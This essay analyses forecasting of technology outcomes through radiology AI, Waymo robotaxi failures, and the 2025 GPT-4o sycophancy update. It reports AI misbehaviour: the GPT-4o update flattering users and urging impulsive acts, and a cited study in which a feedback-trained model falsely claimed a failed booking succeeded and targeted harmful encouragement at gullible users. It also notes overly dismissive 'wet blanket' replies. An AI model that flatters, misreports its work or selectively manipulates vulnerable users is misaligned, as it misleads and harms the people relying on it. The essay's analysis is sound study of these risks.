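When a service gets cheaper or faster, people may use so much more of it that the total work goes up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Something similar had already happened in radiology in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year of the change at Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans, so a CT scan took about half as much of their time as before.

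After radiology departments went digital, the median wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors ordered more scans once results came back quickly enough to change treatment in an emergency. Whole-body CT, previously reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice. Across the United States, the use of imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

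Digital images can't account for all of the 60%, because scanners improved over the same years. The figure also covers every kind of scan, so it doesn't show whether total reading hours rose or fell. Still, it was a useful precedent that Hinton left out of his advice. Hospital managers in 2016 could have described what happened the last time reading got faster, which was reason to doubt that radiologists would run out of work.

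Demand for the work doesn't protect every job from automation. Works in Progress contrasts radiology with content moderation, where machines now make 94% of the decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Moderation mistakes usually do less harm than a missed tumour, and nobody posts more because moderation has become cheaper.

### Early or wrong

Some hospital executives support Hinton's defence that he was wrong only about the timing. Mitchell Katz heads NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. He said at a forum in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. He proposed that AI should read mammograms first and radiologists should check only the abnormal ones. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*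 reports that Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, agreed. David Lubarsky, who heads another New York network, said that when its AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That figure means little without knowing how long doctors followed the women and how many healthy ones the AI flagged.

Radiologists replied angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that letting AI read scans alone would immediately harm and kill patients. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, doubted that the savings would matter, because radiology staff account for less than 1% of the department's budget. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he also argued that the technology isn't ready. Both sides have a stake in the question, since hospital executives want lower costs and radiologists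 want to keep their work. Seth, who thinks AI can't yet read scans alone but probably will one day, works for Rad AI, which sells tools to radiologists.

Katz may well be right that rules are the main obstacle for routine mammograms, but Hinton's forecast would still be wrong, because he needed to forecast the rules too. The rules would not excuse his advice either, since a student who followed it in 2016 would have missed a decade of high pay, and patients would have waited longer.

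European screening programmes can now test whether rules were holding AI back. In September 2026 the German company Vara received European certification for a system that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* adds that the system monitors its own performance at each site and sends all mammograms back to radiologists if the results drift too far. National guidelines still have to permit its use. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, so the system could save radiologists a lot of work.

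If rules were the main barrier, programmes that are free to use such systems should adopt them within a few years without a rise in interval cancers, and the hours radiologists spend per 1,000 mammograms should fall sharply. If programmes don't adopt them even where the rules allow it, cost, liability or doubts about accuracy matter more. Programmes may also adopt the systems while their radiologists move to other scans, in which case AI will have automated the reading of mammograms without replacing radiologists.

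Pay may change before employment does. The breast radiologist Wendie Berg thinks AI could cause "dramatic shifts in compensation" because employers now mostly pay breast radiologists by the amount of work they do (Diagnostic Imaging, *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*, 2026). If AI took the quick, normal mammograms, radiologists would be left with the slow, difficult ones.

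Even a clear success with mammograms would not show whether AI can replace radiologists in the rest of their work. In screening, the reader answers one main question from a standard set of images, while a CT scan of the abdomen can reveal problems in a dozen organs. To test AI on such work, researchers would need to compare AI alone with radiologists on every scan that arrives at many hospitals over several months, including the blurred ones, and follow the patients afterwards. The claim that Hinton was merely early can be tested only if it comes with a new date and something to measure, such as the number of radiologists per million scans in 2031.

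## Robotaxis with few crashes and unforeseen failures

Robotaxis run by Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The prediction that these cars would crash less than people do has been right so far. But the cars have also blocked streets during a power cut, driven past stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes, and these failures were hard to predict from their crash rate.

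### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The percentages that Waymo publishes correspond to roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |

Waymo counts all the crashes, regardless of fault, that it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It calculates human crash rates from police reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for serious crashes, so the 95% figure may slightly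 understate the difference.

Chance can't explain a gap this wide, even though three crashes is a small number. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare events, three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure.

Waymo chose the comparison, but outsiders can check much of it because the company publishes the data behind its figures and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. They also leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. These limits cast little doubt on the claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers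 on the city streets where the cars operate, but they do restrict the claim to those streets and to crashes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, the streets jammed, and police had to direct traffic. Waymo reported in a filing with the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

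Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. This worked at more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes, though, the software sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived together that the remote workers fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for replies.

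*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Fire engines and buses got stuck behind the cars. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests, which had stranded the cars, had also slowed the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

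Nobody would notice the problem in a minor outage. Suppose, for example, that five remote workers each need half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 10 a minute. Each car in the outage drives for an average of 15 minutes between requests, then stops until it gets an answer. With 30 cars, about two requests arrive each minute, and the staff answer them without delay.

With 300 cars, the staff can answer each car only once every 30 minutes. The car spends 15 of those minutes driving, so it must spend the other 15 standing still. Once the queue has built up:

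waiting time = (number of cars)/10 − 15 minutes

| Cars in the outage | Wait for each answer | Cars standing still at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | half a minute | 1 |
| 100 | half a minute | 3 |
| 200 | 5 minutes | 50 |
| 300 | 15 minutes | 150 |
| 600 | 45 minutes | 450 |

The wait hardly changes until there are about 150 cars, and then it rises by a minute for every 10 cars added. A company that had seen only outages with up to 100 cars would have good data showing that the check works, but would badly underestimate the wait with 300. The real jam was probably worse than such a formula would predict, because the cars got in each other's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith describes robotaxis blocking each other and notes that staff may have to move particular cars first to free the rest. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

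In the same example, if the software sent requests half as often, 200 cars would wait half a minute each instead of five minutes. Waymo said after the blackout that it was giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A forecaster would still want to know how many cars the new arrangement can handle, because the fleet keeps growing.

Human drivers also cope badly with traffic lights that have lost power, but they don't all depend on replies from the same few people. The cars in a robotaxi fleet share software and support staff, so one weakness can stop hundreds of them in an afternoon. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the failure during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, and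 it means that tests of single cars would not have revealed the problem.

### Past the stopped school bus

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car that stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and concluded that there had probably been other incidents like this. An email from Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, shows that Austin's school district soon had 19 on record.

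The cause was an interaction between two features. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains that the cars were already programmed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Together, these features sometimes led the software to classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo installed the release on most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September.

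A forecast based on the cars' record around school buses up to August would have been useless by October, because the software had changed. But Waymo could also repair the whole fleet quickly. It sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, but no collisions. Waymo says it believes the update has "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

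The violations continued after the November software update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The update could not have prevented this violation, because the car had stopped and the worker made the error. The human check had also failed during the blackout, when it was too slow.

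In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes NHTSA's filing, notes that the total number of incidents is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the repair failed.

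Without that total, it is hard to tell how well the update worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, whereas the investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the ten months after. Then 60% of the incidents came after the update, but the monthly number fell 70%, from 10 to 3. The update did not end the violations, but a forecast that it would reduce them could still be right.

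### Water, cones and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected the water and classed it as possibly impassable, but the car only slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo then kept its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and said it was still developing a final remedy. The temporary restrictions work only if Waymo can forecast where and when floods are likely.

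The freeway failures described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) began the same month. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it kept track of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, wrote new software, and let the first cars back onto freeways on 25 June. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports that more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona led to the recall.

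The new software was also supposed to slow the cars down in possible construction zones and let remote staff do more to help. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles pointed to three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101. The department also pointed to an incident on Highway 280, where a widely shared video shows a Waymo car trying to pass police who were slowing the traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere.

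Later that month, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes. The only remedy it had ready was to keep the cars off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. The same day, Waymo filed a second recall over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

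Repairs make a deployment more likely to succeed, but the earlier calculation about second attempts assumed that each attempt had an independent chance of working. If engineers misunderstand the cause of a failure, their second repair may fail for the same reason as the first. A recall can also cover failures that look alike from outside but have different causes. A car can enter a closed lane because it missed a sign, misread the cones or swerved away from another hazard, and a repair for one of these problems may not fix the others. Anyone forecasting in July whether Waymo's cars would stay out of closed lanes that autumn should probably have given some weight to the school bus violations, which had continued after an update that Waymo considered effective.

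### What a clean record can prove

Before the first failure of each kind, Waymo had a clean record to point to. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much such a record proves. Suppose that a system fails in a given situation with probability p, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with one, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

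p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a fleet has encountered 1,000 stopped school buses without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is still 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that encounters 1,000 stopped school buses a day could make three illegal passes a day.

Waymo's crash figures show the effect of a small sample. Its cars had no serious crashes in Los Angeles over 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound on their crash rate is 3/67.1, or about 0.045 per million miles. The rate for human drivers there is 0.15, so the cars are almost certainly safer by this measure. The cars also had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but they drove only 8.6 million miles there, so the upper bound is about 0.35, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. Waymo's website lists a 100% reduction for both cities, but the Atlanta figure alone does not establish any reduction. Waymo (2026) had earlier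 calculated that typical drivers would have about 1.2 serious crashes over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Such drivers would have a 30% chance of having none.

The relevant n is the number of times the fleet has met a given situation, which can be tiny for rare situations even when the total mileage is enormous. For a blackout across a third of a city, it may have been zero. If the fleet had come through three such blackouts without trouble, n would still be too small for the approximation, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), would give an upper bound of 63% on the chance of trouble in the next one. The 7,000 dark signals that the cars crossed in San Francisco are a good sample for judging whether one car can cross one junction, but they count as only one case, a failure, for judging whether the fleet can cope with a large blackout.

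The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's fleet had driven about 100 million miles by July 2025, but none of those miles tested how the August software would behave around a school bus. Strictly, the count of miles should restart with each release for any behaviour the release might affect. Engineers can reuse some old evidence if they are confident that a change doesn't affect a situation, but Waymo's engineers presumably didn't expect a new method of predicting traffic to make cars drive past school buses.

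A low crash rate does not show how well robotaxis handle rare situations, because most failures in those situations do not cause crashes. Suppose that a fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 50,000 miles, wrongly passes 5% of them, and causes a serious crash in one of every 1,000 wrong passes. In 271 million miles it would meet about 5,400 buses and pass about 270 illegally. Those passes would be expected to cause only 0.27 additional serious crashes, compared with the 58 serious crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Halving or doubling such a failure rate would hardly change Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes. Cars that block a fire engine without touching anything don't appear in the crash comparison.

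### Which forecast matters more

Waymo's defenders can reasonably say that the overall crash record matters most. If the human benchmark is about right, the cars have avoided around 55 serious crashes, while the school bus and freeway recalls list no collisions. One car did strike a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and federal agencies are investigating. But the crash comparison is designed to count injuries like these, and the total is still low. Banning the cars after the first school bus video would probably have led to more injuries on a city's roads.

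Critics reply that many of these situations were easy to identify in advance. A driver can expect to encounter dark traffic lights, school buses, floods, cones and police officers eventually. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) argues that broken traffic lights should be routine for a self-driving car. Smith calls the blackout conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". He recalls that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended planning for emergencies, and that he and a co-author had called for plans that covered overwhelmed remote staff. In the months before Waymo won approval for commercial service in August 2023, local officials documented dozens of cases of autonomous vehicles stopping and blocking traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

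The critics have the better argument about the blackout. Waymo knew how many cars and staff it had, and roughly how often cars sent requests at dark signals. It could have used these numbers to estimate the load on its staff, or had a few hundred cars send test requests at once. Neither required predicting when or why the power would fail.

Their case is weaker for the school buses. Testing every release with stopped buses was an obvious precaution, but the fault appeared only in certain circumstances, and a few tests could easily have missed it. By the 3/n rule, engineers need about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100 encounters, and about 3,000 for one that occurs once in 1,000. They can run that many in simulation, but the simulation would have needed realistic buses, traffic and remote workers to produce both the September failures and the one in January.

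After a failure, though, a company knows what to test. Waymo had already seen its cars enter closed lanes in two states, and it chose when to return them to freeways. The second round of freeway incidents is therefore harder to excuse than the first, even if the causes turn out to be different.

The worst outcome may not be in the record yet. During an earthquake, a city could lose its traffic lights and phone networks together, just when ambulances need clear streets. Koopman told Insurance Journal that after the blackout, regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that the cars will handle an earthquake properly (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). More miles of ordinary driving can't provide that proof, but Waymo could provide some of it by disconnecting a large group of cars from their remote staff on closed roads and measuring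 how many clear the way for an ambulance.

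## A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Waymo discovered how its August 2025 software behaved around school buses only after installing it on most of its fleet. OpenAI likewise discovered a problem with an update to ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, only after the release had begun. It started releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, on 24 April 2025 and knew about the problem by Sunday 27 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

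Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Praising a business plan, for example, is sycophantic if the plan is hopeless but not if it is sound. This makes sycophancy awkward to test for, because the tester has to know whether the user is right.

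### How helpful changes added up

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI often tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in a single model. It trained the model on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning. In that stage the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

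OpenAI meant the April update to make better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and fresher data. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give replies. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

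Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the main reward signal scores a frank reply 10 points above a flattering one. Three changes each give the flattering reply another 4 points. An engineer who tests each change separately sees nothing wrong, because the frank reply still leads by 6 points. Together, the changes put the flattering reply 2 points ahead, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. The real effects were surely less tidy, because memory and fresher data aren't reward signals.

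### What the testers noticed

OpenAI also ran automated tests of the combined model on fixed sets of questions, including some about behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered topics such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people using the old one. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

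Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some thought it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had told them to look for, and they had no numbers to support their concerns. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had good scores and that users liked. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

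The company started the release on a Thursday and finished it on the Friday. Late on Sunday it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin" (Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). OpenAI published the fuller account on 2 May.

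### Why good ratings misled

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of its release process. The user ratings could not substitute for a test, because people tend to like sycophantic replies.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured this in two experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers assigned each person either a sycophantic version or a non-sycophantic one. Those with the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the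 other experiment, 804 people read a reply to an imaginary dispute, and the effects on judgement were larger. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the effect on whether people actually apologised is unknown.

A larger A/B test would not have shown OpenAI that the update was a mistake, because if people prefer flattering replies, adding participants only makes the company more certain that the update is an improvement.

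Users also rate each reply before they can see the effect of many such replies. Someone who is thinking of leaving a job may enjoy one encouraging reply without harm. The same encouragement every evening for a month could lead them to resign, but by then they have already given each reply a thumbs-up. In its first explanation of the update, OpenAI admitted that it "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

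An experiment published five months before the update had shown that training on user feedback can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see, and it learned to claim that the booking had worked. In another, only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise them and give it to them, while behaving well with everyone else. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have had a 36% chance of encountering none of those users.

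Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so their results don't show how often real ratings produce such behaviour, but they do show that a company using ratings in training needs another way to check the result.

### A known problem

Critics can fairly argue that OpenAI should have foreseen this. Researchers had reported in 2022 that chatbots echo their users' stated views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) documented the problem in several companies' assistants and traced part of it to training data. The study used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected which reply people preferred. People favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, although they also favoured truthful ones. OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already warned against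 flattery, as Fortune reported.

A forecaster who knew that OpenAI was adding users' ratings to its rewards could therefore have predicted more flattery, though probably not how much. Published tests also existed, and even a crude one would probably have detected the change in GPT-4o, since users noticed it within days. The tests might have missed subtler manipulation, because several of the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained scored no worse on such tests than before.

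More recent research suggests that ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Before training on people's preferences between replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This helps explain why chatbots are sycophantic in general, but not why a chatbot that had already been through all these stages became noticeably more sycophantic after a single update.

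The effect of ratings also depends on who gives them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three collections of human choices between replies and found only a weak overall preference for agreement, but the collections differed sharply when the user had made a mistaken moral claim. In those cases, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the reply they prefer, by 23.4 percentage points. In a project that recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values, it lost more often than it won, by 2.3 points. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button is arguably more like Chatbot Arena.

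OpenAI had also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a broad effect across 14 models. When they put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points.

### The model that people wanted back

OpenAI trained its next model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 0.052 on a new sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice.

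Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the response as the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. The company had assumed that almost everyone would welcome a better model, but Fortune (2025) reported complaints that GPT-5 felt like an "overworked secretary". Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes a user who relied on the old model for creative work, roleplay and "emotional nuance". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes another user, whose post had 10,000 upvotes, as saying that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

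Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Free users did not get it back. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said he had not expected such strong attachment to the model (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry*). Altman wrote that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 was better in most ways (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

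OpenAI may have been right about the average user, but ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, so even if 99% of them had welcomed the change, 7 million would not have. The company also had some warning, since it had written in its account of the April update that people were increasingly using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI could not tell from a lower sycophancy score how those people would feel about losing a model they confided in, but it could have asked them, or removed GPT-4o for a small group first.

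OpenAI handled the second removal differently. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It had already made newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone, and only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. The share among subscribers must have been higher, because only they could choose it. The company said it expected some users to be frustrated, and some were. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who were trying to recreate the model.

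### Small rates and many users

Even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentages of users who show signs of a crisis or of emotional reliance on the chatbot. The Decoder converted these percentages into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
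|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is somewhere between 1.2 million and about 3 million. Multiplying it by 52 wouldn't give a yearly figure, because many of the same people may show these signs week after week. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People in crisis talk to whatever is available, and any service with 800 million users will have many users in crisis.

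False alarms could account for a good part of these numbers, as OpenAI warns. Suppose that 400,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detection software finds 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 240,000 people. The total is then about 560,000, which matches the estimate in the table, but 43% of those people were flagged wrongly and the software missed 80,000 who do show signs. OpenAI says its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

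A small trial can miss harm to vulnerable people because it includes so few of them. If 10,000 users try an update for a week, roughly 7 will show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the update made replies worse for all 7 and they all gave it a thumbs-down, the share of satisfied users would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. At the same rate, about 350,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025 would show such signs in a week.

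Lawsuits are another source of evidence. OpenAI reports that a court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. Such cases may establish what happened to particular people, but not how common it is.

### Testing for it since

After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the ratings were good. It has since begun testing for other problems too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from two of these tests, run on an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and its October replacement. The share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% in conversations about emotional reliance, and from 27% to 93% in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

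Neither test existed when the August version came out, so OpenAI released it without knowing how badly it would do. The scores exaggerate the problem, though, because the company built the tests from cases that its existing models handled poorly. They probably exaggerate the improvement too. Unacceptable replies fell by about 90% on the mental health test, but OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65% in real conversations on the same subject.

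Developers have also begun to test for harm that builds up over a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger usually isn't clear from any single message. Anthropic has its newer models take over partway through difficult conversations that older models sometimes handled badly. On this test, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

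User preferences help little in judging such work. In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so their preferences alone would have given OpenAI no reason to add the feature.

A model can also become too discouraging. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively dismissive or moralising. A developer that tested only for flattery would miss this. Users' ratings, which misled OpenAI in April 2025, would probably reveal the problem quickly, because few users rate such responses highly.

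## Uses and side effects that nobody forecast

OpenAI built its tests for emotional reliance and delusions from conversations that its existing models had handled badly. A company can test a model only for outcomes it has thought of, and forecasters have the same limit. They may never ask about a use that turns out well, or about effects on people who don't use the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a model has to reach a million people before anyone discovers some of the things it can do. If one user in 100,000 would think of a particular use, a group of 1,000 testers has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a million users will include about ten. People can type anything into a chatbot, so there are many such uses.

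In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose models to read old ciphers, rebuild the code of video games and write research papers. Much of what the models did was predictable from their abilities, but the effects on hobbyists and volunteer moderators were much harder to predict.

### Old ciphers

In 1809 Napoleon had a coded letter written to his general Marmont about the positions of French and allied troops. Nobody had fully read it until Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the model solved its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters in six hours, and that Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*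 (2026), he supplied one blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs normally done by different specialists.

The letter was probably easier than its age suggests. The work could have taken a person weeks without digital tools, and historians had more important things to do, so the letter sat in an online archive. Church thinks AI mostly contributed persistence.

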